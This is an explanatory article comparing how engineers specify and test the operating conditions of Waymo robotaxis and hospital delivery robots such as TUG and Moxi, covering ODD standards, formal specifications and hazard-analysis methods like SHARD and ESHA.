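# Predicting the operating conditions of self-driving cars and hospital delivery robots

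## The two machines and the question asked about them

A self-driving taxi and a hospital delivery robot both move among people with nobody at the controls. Before either machine goes into service, its engineers try to list its operating conditions, meaning all the places, weather, objects, people and events that can affect whether it works safely. They design and test the machine against that list. It may still meet a condition they left off, with no driver or porter there to take over.

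Marron, Limonad and colleagues (2020) asked in *Expecting the Unexpected* whether an engineer can predict all the conditions and events that a self-driving car or a hospital delivery robot may encounter. "Clearly the answer is negative," they wrote. Engineers still need to know how far prediction can go, which methods predict the most, and what kinds of conditions tend to go unpredicted.

Self-driving cars and hospital delivery robots are a good pair to compare because both must work around people who are neither their users nor their operators, yet they differ in almost everything else. Harel, Marron and Sifakis (2020), in *Autonomics*, define a system's external environment as all the entities with which it might interact, and they stress the importance of these people. A pedestrian on a crossing has had no training in how to behave near a robotaxi, and a visitor looking for the maternity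 ward has been told nothing about the delivery robot coming the other way.

### The robotaxi

A robotaxi is a car that carries paying passengers without a driver. Waymo, a subsidiary of Alphabet, runs the largest American service. It operated in 15 US cities in November 2026, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). Its fleet had 4,000 vehicles in October and is planned to reach 20,000 by the end of 2027, according to *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026). State data reported in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) show 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September, or about 51,000 a day, with no passenger aboard for nearly half of the miles.

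The cars sense their surroundings with cameras, radar and lidar, an instrument that measures distance by timing the reflections of laser pulses. Cameras capture signs and signal colours but work poorly in glare. Radar measures speed well and works in rain, and lidar gives the shape and position of nearby things. Before opening an area to passengers, the company makes a detailed map of things that rarely move, such as lanes, kerbs, traffic lights and crossings. The software matches sensor readings to this map to locate the car, and can then focus on what the map does not contain, such as other vehicles, people or a mattress in the road. The map is itself a prediction that the mapped features will stay where they are, and it becomes wrong when, for example, roadworks shift a lane.

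A self-driving car weighs about two tonnes and travels at the speed of the traffic around it. It shares the road with drivers, cyclists, pedestrians, police officers and road crews. Harel and colleagues list some situations that human drivers handle routinely but that were still difficult for automated cars when they wrote: cyclists who weave between road and pavement, police instructions given by voice or gesture, poorly marked diversions, a flood or rockfall that emergency crews have not yet reached, and a passenger who urgently wants to get out where there is no safe place to stop.

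Stopping is the obvious response when a machine can't determine how to proceed, but a car stopped in a live lane may cause a collision or hold up an ambulance, and it may have a passenger inside. Paoletto mentions videos of Waymo cars stuck between railway crossings and halted at junctions during a power cut. Nobody in the car has the job of driving it away. Waymo relies on remote assistance, in which people at a distance advise or direct a machine that signals for help. Stumpf (2026), in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, lists these staff among the things the company needs to grow.

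### The hospital robots

Hospital delivery robots move items around the building so that nurses and porters have more time for other work. They carry medicines, meals, linen and rubbish, and PYMNTS's *Robots Give Hospitals More Capacity Without Adding Beds* (2026) also lists laboratory specimens and empty beds moved between floors.

The older of the two machines is the TUG, made by the Pittsburgh company Aethon. UNC Hospitals in North Carolina has used TUGs in its laboratory since 2008, and UNC Health Care's *The TUG robots are coming* (2018) announced a fleet that would grow to 18. The Catholic Health Association's *Robots wheel their way into staff support roles at hospitals* (2023) describes six TUGs at Mercy Hospital Jefferson, a 251-bed hospital in Missouri. Each is about 90 cm tall and looks like a washing machine from the front. Together they covered 5,500 miles in a year, or about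 two and a half miles a day each. A pharmacist loads a drawer and assigns it a stop, where a staff member opens it with a personal ID and a fingerprint. If nobody comes within ten minutes, the robot moves on.

Aethon maps the building before the robots start work and monitors them remotely afterwards. Aethon's *T3 and T3XL* describes its cart-carrying models, which use 3D sensors and side-mounted lidar and exchange messages with lifts and automatic doors. They can request an empty lift, which avoids the difficulty of sharing one with passengers. The larger model carries up to 454 kg at no more than 76 cm per second, about half a normal walking pace, according to Aethon's data sheet, *T3XL*. A two-tonne car at 50 km/h has on the order of a thousand times as much kinetic energy as that robot fully loaded at top speed, but the robot can still crush a foot or knock down a frail patient.

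Moxi, from Diligent Robotics in Austin, Texas, looks more like a person. It weighs about 136 kg, stands up to about 1.4 m tall and has a torso, one arm and three drawers that staff unlock with their badges. *Nurse's Mechanical Helper* explains that the first generation steered using a front-facing camera, a rear-facing lidar and sound cues. Moxi can use its arm to work doors and lifts, according to the American Hospital Association's *Collaborative Robot Aims to Ease Stress on Nurses*, so it depends less on the building's systems than a TUG does. The Robot Report's *Five years of operation shape Diligent Robotics rollout of Moxi 2.0* (2026) covers a second version, which began to reach hospitals in August 2026. This version has faster perception and runs all its safety functions on board, so they still work when the Wi-Fi drops. In the same article, Diligent's chief executive, Andrea Thomaz,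 said that the first generation "often had to move conservatively" among the people, doors and carts of a hospital corridor.

Fleet sizes are harder to determine for hospital robots than for robotaxis. Serve Robotics (2026), the pavement-delivery company that bought Diligent, reported in January that nearly 100 Moxi robots were in more than 25 hospital facilities and that Moxi robots had made 1.25 million deliveries. In August, Serve Robotics (2026) reported two new hospitals for the first half of the year, but its robot count by then combined indoor and outdoor machines. Aethon's product pages give no total. By January, Moxi robots had made fewer deliveries in their entire history than the number of rides Waymo gave in California in one month, so Waymo will encounter a condition that arises once in a million trips much sooner.

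When a hospital delivery robot pauses, it usually does little harm. A TUG that waits behind a parked bed delays some linen. But a delay could be serious for the medical supply robot that Harel and colleagues imagine hurrying down a crowded corridor with a life-saving delivery, and a robot that freezes in a lift doorway stops everyone else from using the lift. The Robot Report gives Moxi's average task time as 20 to 26 minutes, and a robot so cautious that it stopped for every passing visitor would soon not be worth using.

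### How their surroundings differ

| | Robotaxi | Hospital delivery robot |
|---|---|---|
| Who controls the surroundings | No single body: cities, utilities, contractors and other road users all change them | The hospital controls the building, staff and rules, but has limited control over patients and visitors |
| How fast they change | Traffic within a second, roadworks overnight | People and beds within seconds, furniture daily, building works over weeks |
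| Whether stopping is safe | Sometimes; a stopped car can be a hazard | Usually, except in lift doorways, at fire doors or in an emergency |
| Who can help on the spot | Passengers, passers-by and police, none of whom has the job of driving the car | Nurses, porters and other staff, often within earshot |
| What failures must be reported publicly (US) | Crashes above a set threshold, to the federal road-safety regulator | Nothing specific to delivery robots; general workplace-injury rules apply |

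Because of the difference in the first row, the hospital has an option that a robotaxi company lacks. If a robot cannot handle a corridor, the hospital can close the corridor to it, move the furniture or tell the staff. Waymo can keep its cars off a street, but it cannot stop the street from changing.

The last row affects how much outsiders can learn. Since 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road-safety regulator, has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems, and it publishes the data. An American hospital must tell the workplace-safety agency if an accident kills or hospitalizes an employee. It records lesser incidents, such as a visitor's bruised ankle or a blocked corridor, only in its own files, if at all. Most public accounts of these robots come from their makers and from hospitals that chose to use them, so a lack of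 reported failures is weak evidence that failures are rare.

### Operational domain, design domain, hazard and scenario

The operational domain is the set of conditions that exist where people use the machine, whether or not its designers listed them. It might include a street parade for a robotaxi, or a corridor full of mattresses on delivery day for a hospital robot. The operational design domain, or ODD, is the stated set of conditions in which the designers intend the machine to work. The term comes from SAE J3016, a standard that defines the vocabulary of driving automation, published by the engineering body SAE International. *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles* (Shakeri, 2024) quotes the standard's definition of an ODD as the operating conditions under which a system is "specifically designed to function". An ODD can limit the environment,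 geography and time of day, and can require certain traffic or road features to be present or absent. Shakeri makes the fair complaint that the standard never defines "operating condition".

Shakeri's own definition of the ODD is mathematical. The surroundings are described by attributes A₁, A₂, …, Aₙ, and Dᵢ is the set of values that attribute Aᵢ can take. The operational domain is every possible combination of values, D₁ × D₂ × … × Dₙ, and the ODD is the part of it in which a list of statements all hold. In Shakeri's example, a car may drive only on motorways, only where there are no pedestrians, and only at speeds up to 60 km/h. Road type has three values (motorway, regional, rural) and pedestrians are either present or absent, which makes six combinations. Only one of these, a motorway without pedestrians, is in the ODD, and only at the permitted speeds.

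The weak point is the choice of attributes. Shakeri notes that some standards treat the type of asphalt as relevant, while others leave it out as too fine a detail. A model without that attribute treats two roads that differ only in their surface as identical, even if the car takes twice as long to stop on one of them. The mathematics can show that an ODD is a subset of the modelled domain, but not that the model includes everything in the street.

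An ODD can also change quickly. *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026) reports that this expansion happened in a single week in October. Two weeks later, on 11 November, California began barring Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, after what the state's Department of Motor Vehicles called recurring incursions into active construction zones. Waymo also restricted its freeway service in other markets.

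Hospital robots have ODDs too, although their makers seldom use the term. The T3XL data sheet limits the robot to interior use, door thresholds no higher than 12.7 mm, floor gaps no wider than 31.75 mm and slopes no steeper than 1 in 12. Mercy's *TUG Autonomous Mobile Robots* tells patients that the robots travel in halls and lifts but do not enter patient rooms or some other patient areas. An ODD applies to one product in one configuration. The T3XL must stay indoors, for example, but TUGs at Mercy Hospital Jefferson tow rubbish to an outdoor skip. The data sheet's limits all concern the building and do not mention wet floors, trailing cables or a patient asleep in a wheelchair, so the installer has to consider those separately.

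A hazard is a situation that can lead to harm, such as a robotaxi heading at speed towards a lane where people are working, or a loaded robot blocking a corridor that a resuscitation team needs. A scenario is a sequence of events in given surroundings, described in enough detail for engineers to run it as a test and see whether something goes wrong. For example, the car might be driving at dusk in light rain when a cyclist pulls out from behind a parked van on the right, 20 metres ahead. The robot might be starting to roll out of a lift on the fourth floor just as a patient pushing a drip stand steps in.

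### Three ways a prediction fails

Suppose that firefighters have laid a hose across a street and a robotaxi approaches. If the operating conditions don't include fire hoses and nothing in the design deals with them, the failure is an omission. If hoses are on the list and the software has a category for them, but the car mistakes this wet, dark hose for a seam in the tarmac, it is a recognition failure. If the car identifies the hose correctly and stops short of it, but blocks the only gap through which the next fire engine can pass, it is a response failure, because the prediction and perception were correct but the action was wrong.

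Marron and colleagues define an object or event as unexpected for a system if the system has no representation of that kind of thing, or if it has one but cannot connect the object or event to it while running. These two cases correspond closely to omission and recognition failure. Their definition excludes response failure, since a hose that the car has correctly identified is no longer unexpected. Response failure still belongs with the other two, because engineers who list a condition are also predicting that the machine's planned reaction will suit it.

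The distinction matters mostly because each kind of failure needs a different repair. If the engineers omitted a condition, they need a better way of searching for conditions. If the condition was already on their list, as "fire hose" was, but the machine failed to recognise it, they need to examine the sensors or the training data. If the machine recognised the condition but responded wrongly, they need to examine the rules or learned behaviour that determine what it does next.

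Real events are harder to sort this way. The result depends largely on how coarse the list is. If an engineer wrote "objects lying on the road", the engineer can say that this covered hoses, and a critic can reply that the phrase was too general to prepare the car for any particular object. A bystander who sees a robotaxi drive over a hose cannot tell whether the designers forgot hoses or the cameras failed to detect this one. Finding out requires the design documents and the car's logs, and the company usually holds both. One event can also involve more than one failure, as when a hospital robot mistakes a glass door for open space, touches it, and then keeps pushing.

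## Writing the operating conditions down as a structured list

Engineers avoid omissions mainly by starting from an existing list. For road vehicles, the main one is ISO 34503, *Road Vehicles* (2023), published by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). It is a taxonomy, a tree of attributes that branches from the general to the particular. The engineer goes through the tree and decides, for each attribute, what the car can handle. Khastgir (2020) set out an earlier version, PAS 1883, for the British Standards Institution (BSI) in *Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)*.

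### The branches of the tree

Both documents start with the same three branches. Scenery covers everything with a fixed location, including things whose state changes, such as traffic lights and lifting bridges. Environmental conditions are weather, particles in the air, light and connectivity (radio links and satellite positioning). Dynamic elements are the things that move, including the car itself, whose speed counts as an attribute.

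The scenery branch extends at least six levels below the top of the tree. ISO divides scenery into zones, drivable area, junctions, special structures, basic road structures and temporary structures. Drivable area then divides into type, geometry, lanes, signs, edge and surface. The 2020 edition of PAS 1883 divides surface into material, damage, and conditions caused by weather or traffic. These conditions include ice, flooding, mirage, snow, standing water, wetness and contamination, and Khastgir gives leaves, oil, mud and rocks as examples of contamination.

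The fire hose across the street has no obvious place in the tree. It might count as surface contamination, or as a temporary structure, the group that includes roadworks and refuse collection. Both documents let engineers add attributes, and ISO asks them to put each addition in the right group and justify it. But engineers will add an attribute for hoses only if they have already thought of hoses. To find what the tree lacks, they need other methods, such as guide words, which are prompts that analysts apply one after another.

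BSI has since changed PAS 1883 from a specification into a guide to using the ISO standard. *Operational design domain. Implementation of BS ISO 34503:2023. Guide* (2025) replaced the 2020 specification. BSI removed what ISO had superseded, explained the grammar of ODD statements further, and added examples and attributes for types of motor vehicle and for vulnerable road users, such as pedestrians and cyclists. The scope that BSI published for consultation, in *PAS 1883 Operational design domain*, included detailed examples of how to describe wind and rain in space and time.

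### Including, excluding and allowing on condition

Shakeri objects to the name "ODD taxonomy" because the tree is the same for every car. The tree describes the operational domain, and an ODD exists only once an engineer has specified which parts of that domain a particular car can handle. The engineer does this with statements that include a condition, exclude it, or allow it only when something else holds.

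Khastgir gives a sample ODD in two forms. The first is a checklist with a row for each attribute and an entry such as "Yes", "No" or "Minimum 3.7 m". The second is a set of formulaic sentences that allow motorways, radial roads and distributor roads, do not allow minor roads, and end with an exception: "In rainfall we do not allow [motorways]." The checklist has no row for this exception because the exception involves two attributes, road type and rainfall.

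Khastgir also includes an ODD from the Capri project's trial of driverless shuttles in the Queen Elizabeth Olympic Park in London. The shuttles could use shared paths in winds up to 15 m/s and rain up to 10 mm/h, among pedestrians, animals and other non-motorised traffic. This ODD is also written both as a checklist and as sentences, but the two differ on snow and standing water. The checklist allows them in "small depths only", while the sentences set no depth limit. Someone evidently dropped the qualifier when copying, and the checklist doesn't give a number for "small".

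### The same list in symbols

In Shakeri's model, the ODD is the set of combinations of attribute values that satisfy the specification, which is a list of statements. A basic statement compares one attribute with one value, as in "road type = motorway" or "speed ≤ 60". Engineers can negate statements (¬) and join them with "and" (∧).

The conditions around the car at a given moment form a combination, c = (a₁, a₂, …, aₙ), which the standards call the current operational domain. The car is inside its ODD exactly when c satisfies the specification.

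Shakeri leaves conditional statements for later work, but "not" and "and" are enough to write one. ISO's example is a car that may drive at up to 70 km/h in dry weather and 40 km/h in rain:

(speed ≤ 70) ∧ ¬(rain ∧ speed > 40)

This is also why a checklist that treats each attribute separately fails. It can list the permitted speeds and kinds of weather, but it cannot rule out a particular combination of them. Here the vehicle may drive at 70 km/h and may drive in rain, but not both at once. An engineer who has only the checklist must either forbid 70 km/h in all weather or permit it in the rain.

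Rafie, Schindler and Rausch (2025), in *VeriODD*, work through an example for a parking-assistance system. The parking space must be more than 12 metres long and on a curve. The system must not use it if the surface has a puddle or snow and the space is on the hard shoulder or partly in the car's own lane. In symbols:

(length > 12 ∧ curve) ∧ ¬[(puddle ∨ snow) ∧ (shoulder ∨ partly in lane)]

where ∨ means "or". They then test a 13-metre space on a curve, covered in snow, on the shoulder. The first part is true, but so is the part in square brackets, which makes the whole formula false and puts the space outside the ODD. The same snow-covered space away from the shoulder and the lane would pass, since the exclusion needs both a bad surface and a bad location. That may be what the designers wanted. A hurried reader who sees snow listed under "unsupported" conditions could easily conclude that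 the system never parks on snow.

### What a computer can do with it

A person can check that example by hand, but an ODD with hundreds of attributes needs software. VeriODD translates the list into formulas and passes them to a solver, a program that searches for values that make a formula true. If the solver finds none for the ODD alone, the ODD contradicts itself and doesn't allow the car to drive anywhere. When the software adds the current conditions, the solver checks whether the car is inside the ODD. Rafie and colleagues tested up to 5,000 situations against an ODD with 1,000 variables, and the running time grew roughly in proportion to the number of situations.

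Companies also need to exchange ODDs with each other and with regulators. ASAM (2025), an association of carmakers, suppliers and research institutes, released the first version of a common format, OpenODD, in April 2025. The same ODD can be written as a spreadsheet, as structured text or in a language for test scenarios, and software can convert between them. In the Capri example, automatic conversion would have kept the depth limit.

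An earlier concept paper from ASAM describes several uses for such a file. A test engineer could check whether a scenario lies inside the ODD, and a data scientist could see which scenarios a new version adds or removes. A city could publish its own conditions for comparison with a car's ODD. In the paper's example, the city has dense traffic, cyclists, fog and snow, but the car's ODD covers only medium traffic and excludes cyclists, fog and snow, so the car is not allowed to drive itself there.

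The comparison also shows different speeds, up to 60 km/h for the city and 50 km/h for the car. ASAM explains that this mismatch is harmless because the city's figure describes the surrounding traffic, while the car's figure is its own top speed. A car limited to 50 km/h can cope with faster vehicles around it. Software that only compared the numbers would have reported a fault, so somebody still has to know what each attribute means.

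A format can also catch careless entries. *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) presents the ISO tree as a template in Pkl, a configuration language from Apple. The template rejects lane widths outside 2.7 to 3.2 metres. It has no default for which side of the road traffic drives on, so an engineer must choose one to produce an ODD. These checks apply only to attributes in the template, so a complete, consistent file can still omit a condition such as the presence of fire hoses.

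### How finely to divide an attribute

Khastgir suggests five bands for rain: light (under 2.5 mm/h), moderate (up to 7.6), heavy (up to 50), violent (up to 100) and cloudburst. Under ISO's rule, an engineer who includes a parent attribute also includes everything below it, even if it isn't listed. An engineer who writes "rain: yes" is therefore saying the car can drive through a cloudburst. If the car can handle only light rain, the engineer has to specify that band.

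The suggested rainfall bands may not match a machine's limit. Capri's limit of 10 mm/h falls inside the heavy band, which extends to 50 mm/h, so neither "moderate" nor "heavy" would have described it accurately. A number is better than a label here, but it also needs an averaging time and an area. Khastgir warns that rainfall at the car's exact position can be much higher than the average over a minute or over one square of a weather radar image. ISO lets manufacturers include duration in the limit, for example by allowing up to two minutes of heavy rain.

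Each extra value multiplies the combinations that engineers have to test, so it is useful to add detail only where the car's behaviour changes. If its cameras and brakes perform identically in 3 and 7 mm/h of rain, dividing that range only adds work. Engineers usually learn where behaviour changes from testing, which is one reason ISO expects them to revise the ODD during development.

### Attributes that depend on each other

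Rain and speed are a simple pair of conditions. Khastgir also advises developers to consider combinations of weather, such as heavy rain with a strong breeze. A car might pass separate tests in rain and wind but fail when wind blows a lorry's spray across its sensors. Skoglund and colleagues give an example of a dependency within the scenery, where an ODD that includes lorries must have lanes wider than 2.6 metres.

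ISO requires developers to state the relationships between attributes in a set format, which helps with the dependencies they know about. Even ten attributes make 45 pairs and 120 groups of three. Nobody writes a statement for each, so engineers rely on experience to judge which ones matter.

### What to do with anything the list leaves out

An ODD needs a rule for conditions it does not mention. A permissive ODD allows them, and a restrictive one forbids them. A blank ODD therefore lets the car drive anywhere if it is permissive and nowhere if it is restrictive.

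Shakeri's basic assumption is the permissive rule, under which a car may use all road types if its specification does not mention them. ASAM recommends the restrictive rule as the overall setting, and Skoglund and colleagues adopt it. The definition of an ODD supports the restrictive rule, since nobody can have designed a car specifically for a condition that nobody foresaw. The rule also rightly puts the burden of proof on the company, which has to make a claim before it can rely on it.

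The restrictive rule would be unworkable if applied to every detail, though, because the first unlisted pushchair or road sign would put the car outside its ODD. *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (2025) proposes a compromise for farm machinery that resembles ISO's rule for parent attributes. Under this scheme, an attribute that the ODD does not mention is forbidden, but listing an attribute allows everything beneath it. For example, listing "tractors" allows tractors of every colour and power.

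Zones are the important case for robotaxis. Under ISO's rule, an ODD that includes a zone includes everything inside it unless the engineer explicitly excludes something. A company that defines its service mainly by a boundary on a map has therefore included any parades, burst water mains and fire hoses within that boundary in its ODD, even if the rest of the ODD is restrictive.

More basically, the restrictive rule does not help the car notice a hose. It settles whether the designers intended the car to drive over one, which matters to an investigator afterwards. A car cannot tell that a condition has put it outside its ODD if it has no representation of that condition. ASAM therefore treats completeness as relative. An ODD can assign every attribute in its tree to the inside or the outside, but the tree can never be exhaustive. ISO likewise expects conditions beyond the ODD in all practical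 cases, and asks for designs that can respond to them by reaching a minimal risk condition, which is a stable stopped state.

### The hospital survey

Other industries have borrowed the idea. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) describes a taxonomy for autonomous ships, and the farm-machinery scheme is another example. Indoor service robots appear to have no standard ODD taxonomy, although one may exist in a standard that ODD researchers do not cite.

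The closest equivalent is ISO 13482, a safety standard for service robots. Its second edition, which will replace the 2014 edition, was a final draft in the approval phase in mid-2026, according to ISO's *Robotics*. The standard excludes medical applications. A cart that moves linen presumably still counts as a commercial service robot, but it is less clear whether one that carries a patient's medicines does.

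ISO's 2024 draft, *Robotics*, is organized by the ways a robot can cause harm. It has clauses on batteries, the robot's shape, noise, instability while carrying loads, collisions, and people's awareness of the robot. An annex lists significant hazards over about seven pages. Some clauses cover the surroundings, including environmental conditions, sensing of the travel surface, and working with a lift. An engineer can use the hazard list to consider what might go wrong in a corridor, but still needs a separate description of the corridor.

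That description comes from a survey of the building. The survey has to cover every route the robot will use, and at MacNeal Hospital near Chicago the Moxi robots have programmed routes within and between two towers, as the Catholic Health Association reports. A surveyor needs to record at least the following:

- the clear width of each corridor at its narrowest, with the usual trolleys and beds in place
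- doors, and whether they open automatically, by a signal from the robot or only by hand
- lifts, including who else needs them and what they do during a fire alarm
- ramps, thresholds, gaps and floor coverings
- wireless coverage along the whole route, including inside the lifts
- wards and rooms that the robot must not enter, and the hours when it may run.

Research projects show why each of these deserves a visit. *Path Planning of a Mobile Delivery Robot Operating in a Multi-Story Building* assumes a detailed map, fixed delivery points, lifts that a robot can call by radio and room doors that are already open. These assumptions amount to an ODD, although the paper does not call them one. Many buildings would not meet them. *On realizing autonomous transport services in multi story buildings* suggests that such demands may be one reason so few assistive robots have reached the market,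 since the robots needed a building without barriers, expensive changes to the building, or people to help them.

The map can be wrong from the start. In a hospital field test, *Scalable and heterogenous mobile robot fleet-based task automation in crowded hospital environments* found that maps of large areas tend to be skewed, because small errors in the robot's estimate of its position add up. The team recommends mapping small sections, joining them by hand, and then looking for false obstacles, such as a blocked patch in the middle of an empty hallway. The team also preferred a 4G connection to the hospital's public Wi-Fi and stressed the need to check for places with no signal.

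Even a perfect map omits things that move. *An in-situ participatory approach for assistive robots* describes a robot whose laser scanner could misread or overlook carts and trolleys in hospital corridors, so the team added a depth camera. This kind of scanner measures distances in one horizontal plane, where a trolley may appear as four thin legs with space between them.

The survey also has to suit the robot. *Impact of smart and digital transformation on pharmacy intravenous admixture services* lists a speed of 2.0 metres per second for its infusion-delivery robot, more than two and a half times the top speed of Aethon's largest cart. The faster robot may be unsafe at a blind corner that the cart can take safely.

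### Ten lines for each machine

The two lists below are illustrations, and no company wrote them. Most of the figures are invented, but the rain bands come from PAS 1883 and the threshold height comes from Aethon's data sheet. The last column marks the conditions that the machine cannot measure with the sensors it is likely to carry.

| | ODD for a robotaxi district | Can the car measure it? |
|---|---|---|
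| 1 | Allow streets inside the mapped district | Yes |
| 2 | Allow roads with speed limits up to 50 km/h; exclude motorways and slip roads | Yes, with its map |
| 3 | Allow lanes at least 2.7 m wide | Yes |
| 4 | Allow wet or dry asphalt; exclude ice | **No**: ice can look like a wet road |
| 5 | Allow standing water up to 5 cm deep | **No**: it sees the surface, not the depth |
| 6 | Allow rain up to 7.6 mm/h, averaged over a minute; above 2.5 mm/h, limit speed to 40 km/h | **No**: it can only estimate the rate |
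| 7 | Allow day and night; exclude fog with visibility under 200 m | Roughly |
| 8 | Exclude streets that the city has closed for an event | **No**, unless there is a barrier or sign |
| 9 | Allow cars, lorries, cyclists, pedestrians and animals | Yes |
| 10 | Allow only streets with a mobile signal good enough for remote assistance | Only where it is now |

| | ODD for a hospital route, pharmacy to fourth-floor ward | Can the robot measure it? |
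|---|---|---|
| 1 | Allow the mapped route; exclude patient rooms | Yes |
| 2 | Allow corridors with at least 1.5 m of clear width | Yes |
| 3 | Allow door thresholds up to 12.7 mm high | **No**: a surveyor measures them beforehand |
| 4 | Exclude floors still wet from cleaning | **No**: the cleaner knows |
| 5 | Allow automatic doors and open doors; exclude closed manual doors | Yes |
| 6 | Allow the service lift when empty; exclude all lifts during a fire alarm | Empty lift yes; alarm **no** |
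| 7 | Allow gaps in Wi-Fi coverage of up to ten seconds | Only where it is now |
| 8 | Exclude any ward closed for infection control | **No**: the ward staff know |
| 9 | Allow the hours from 06:00 to 22:00 | Yes |
| 10 | Allow people on foot, wheelchairs, trolleys and beds; exclude the corridor during a resuscitation call | People yes; call **no** |

ISO's three branches work fairly well indoors. Corridors, doors and lifts are scenery, a ward closed for infection control is a zone, and people and beds are dynamic elements. Weather hardly matters, so connectivity is the main environmental condition.

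Somebody in the hospital usually knows what the robot cannot measure. The cleaner knows that the floor is wet and the switchboard operator knows about the resuscitation call, so the robot needs a message more than a better sensor. The city could likewise tell a robotaxi company about a closed street. But probably nobody has measured the water under the railway bridge or found the ice on the next corner, so the company has to infer both from forecasts or data from other cars.

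Both lists leave things out. The hospital list does not mention animals, so under a restrictive rule a visiting therapy dog puts the robot outside its ODD. The robot would probably register an obstacle of a certain size and wait for it to move, without detecting that it was outside its ODD.

Neither standard specifies how a machine should keep track of such things, because monitoring requirements are outside both the scope of ISO 34503 and the consultation scope of the new PAS 1883. ISO does require developers to define attributes so that the car can detect whether it is still inside its ODD, and line 5 of the robotaxi list does not meet that requirement. An engineer could replace it with a condition the car can detect, such as "exclude streets where water hides the lane markings". The car could then apply the rule by itself, but it would also avoid some streets with only a centimetre of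 water on them.

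## Searching for dangerous conditions that are not on the list

Even a complete ODD would not show which conditions are dangerous. The hospital list above allows beds and corridors with 1.5 m of clear width. A robot 60 cm wide that pauses in such a corridor leaves 90 cm, which is too narrow for most hospital beds. On a quiet afternoon, this delays a porter by a few seconds. If the bed is on its way to an operating theatre, the same pause is a hazard. The ODD describes both situations identically because the danger depends on what the robot does and what other people need at that moment.

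Engineers look for dangerous conditions that are not on the list through hazard analysis, in which a team goes through a description of the machine and asks how each part could lead to harm. Guide words keep the discussion systematic. In HAZOP (hazard and operability studies), a method from the chemical industry, analysts apply words such as "more", "less" and "reverse" to the flow in a pipe. SHARD adapts the idea to computer systems. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) gives SHARD's guide words as omission, commission, early, late and value. "Commission" means the robot acts when no action is called for, and "value" means a quantity such as force is wrong.

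### Methods that follow the assigned job

An analyst who uses these methods usually starts from the machine's tasks. *Environmental Hazard Analysis* (Dogramadzi, Giannaccini and colleagues, 2014) describes a trial of this approach on a design for a robot waiter at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory. The robot was to take an order, fetch the drink from a bar and bring it to the customer. The team broke this job into smaller tasks and, in six sessions between April and June 2011, applied the SHARD guide words to some of them.

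The sessions produced useful results. For "pick up drink", the team noted that the arm might knock over other drinks, that a weak grip might let the cup slip, and that the cup might spin in the gripper and spill. But the team kept departing from the guide words because it could not judge how serious a fault was without knowing what the robot might meet. A robot that crosses the room too fast could knock over a chair, or it could severely injure a child. The guide words gave the team no reason to consider a child who had not ordered a drink.

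Dogramadzi and colleagues found the same gap in published analyses of a robotic walking aid and a therapeutic robot for disabled children. *Hazard analysis of human–robot interactions with HAZOP–UML* (2016), which covers three robot projects, gives another example. In one project, some guide words did not apply because the case study had only one robot and one person, whereas a hospital corridor at visiting time usually has more than one person.

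For most machines the gap does little harm. *Towards an Ontological Framework for Environmental Survey Hazard Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (Harper and Caleb-Solly, 2021) explains that it is usually closed by human operators who supervise the machine or by designers who restrict its surroundings. *Perspectives on Functional Safety Assurance of Construction Robots and their Human-Robot Interaction* (Harper, 2022) gives the example of London's Docklands Light Railway, which has run without drivers since the 1980s on conventional computers. Its designers eliminated most interactions in advance, so the trains do not need to behave intelligently. A driverless pod in less restricted surroundings must deal with far more, and it is much harder to show that its hazard analysis is complete.

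Dogramadzi and colleagues therefore separate mission tasks, which the robot performs to do its job, from non-mission tasks, which it performs to operate in its surroundings without causing harm. A robotaxi performs a mission task when it picks up a passenger. When it waits for ducks to cross the road, it is handling a non-mission interaction, an encounter with something that has no part in its job. The team suspected that non-mission tasks might make up most of what an autonomous robot must be able to do.

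### Surveying everything the robot could meet

Their remedy is Environmental Survey Hazard Analysis (ESHA). In Harper's outline, the team first looks for everything in the surroundings that might require a response from the robot, whether or not it has a part in the job. For each thing, the team works out how the robot should interact with it, then what harm could follow if the interaction went wrong and which design features would prevent this. The team does the ordinary analysis of internal faults afterwards.

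A list of specific things would never end, so the guide words describe things by abstract properties that the robot's sensors might register. They divide everything into background and objects. The background guide words are areas, surfaces, fixed features and ambient conditions (such as light, temperature, noise and radio interference), with "other features" as a reminder to look for anything else.

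An agent is anything that moves with a purpose: a person, an animal, an automatic machine that only does its assigned job, or another autonomous robot. All other objects are grouped by their apparent shape. A distant lamp may appear as a point, a cable as a line, a puddle as a surface and a sofa as a volume. Volumes may be immovable, movable or already moving, like a rolling ball.

The team records its findings in a table. These shortened rows come from three trials of the method, on a robot waiter, a rescue robot and a guide robot for a care home.

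| Object | Interaction | How it could fail | Consequence | Some safety measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liquid or broken glass on a café floor | Drive across the floor | The robot slips | It falls over | Travel slowly; detect irregularities on the floor |
| Edge of a vertical drop in a collapsed building | Avoid the drop | The robot drives over it | Injury to people below; damage to the robot | Scan the ground with several kinds of sensor; fit hooks that catch the edge |
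| Staircase in a care home | Stay off the stairs, which a wheeled robot cannot climb | The robot fails to notice the stairs or takes them for a wall | It falls and may hit the user | Point a sensor at the floor; put a gate at the stairs; train users |

The full staircase entry lists twelve safety measures, including a care home without stairs. Eight change the robot or train its users, and four change the building. A hospital could adopt some of those four, but a robotaxi company has no such control over a public street.

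### What the trials found

People other than ESHA's inventors first used the method at a workshop in September 2011, where four participants spent less than two hours applying it to the robot waiter. Dogramadzi and colleagues report that the participants identified numerous safety requirements for the robot and its surroundings, and would clearly have found more with more time. The participants needed the inventors' help to finish, and they ignored the column for failure details because it was hard to fill in.

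In a session on the rescue robot, none of the researchers or supervisors had enough search and rescue experience to be confident that they had identified the right hazards. They could list burning rooms, exposed cables and cracks in the floor, but a firefighter might have given a quite different list.

In the most extensive trial, a master's student in 2012 studied a robot that guides older people around a care home. The student's list includes full-height mirrors, recently cleaned floors, people on stretchers, guide dogs and children who play with the robot. Several of these also belong on a list for hospitals. The student compiled the care-home list largely by brainstorming and did not survey a care home. The team warns that a commercial product would need such a survey.

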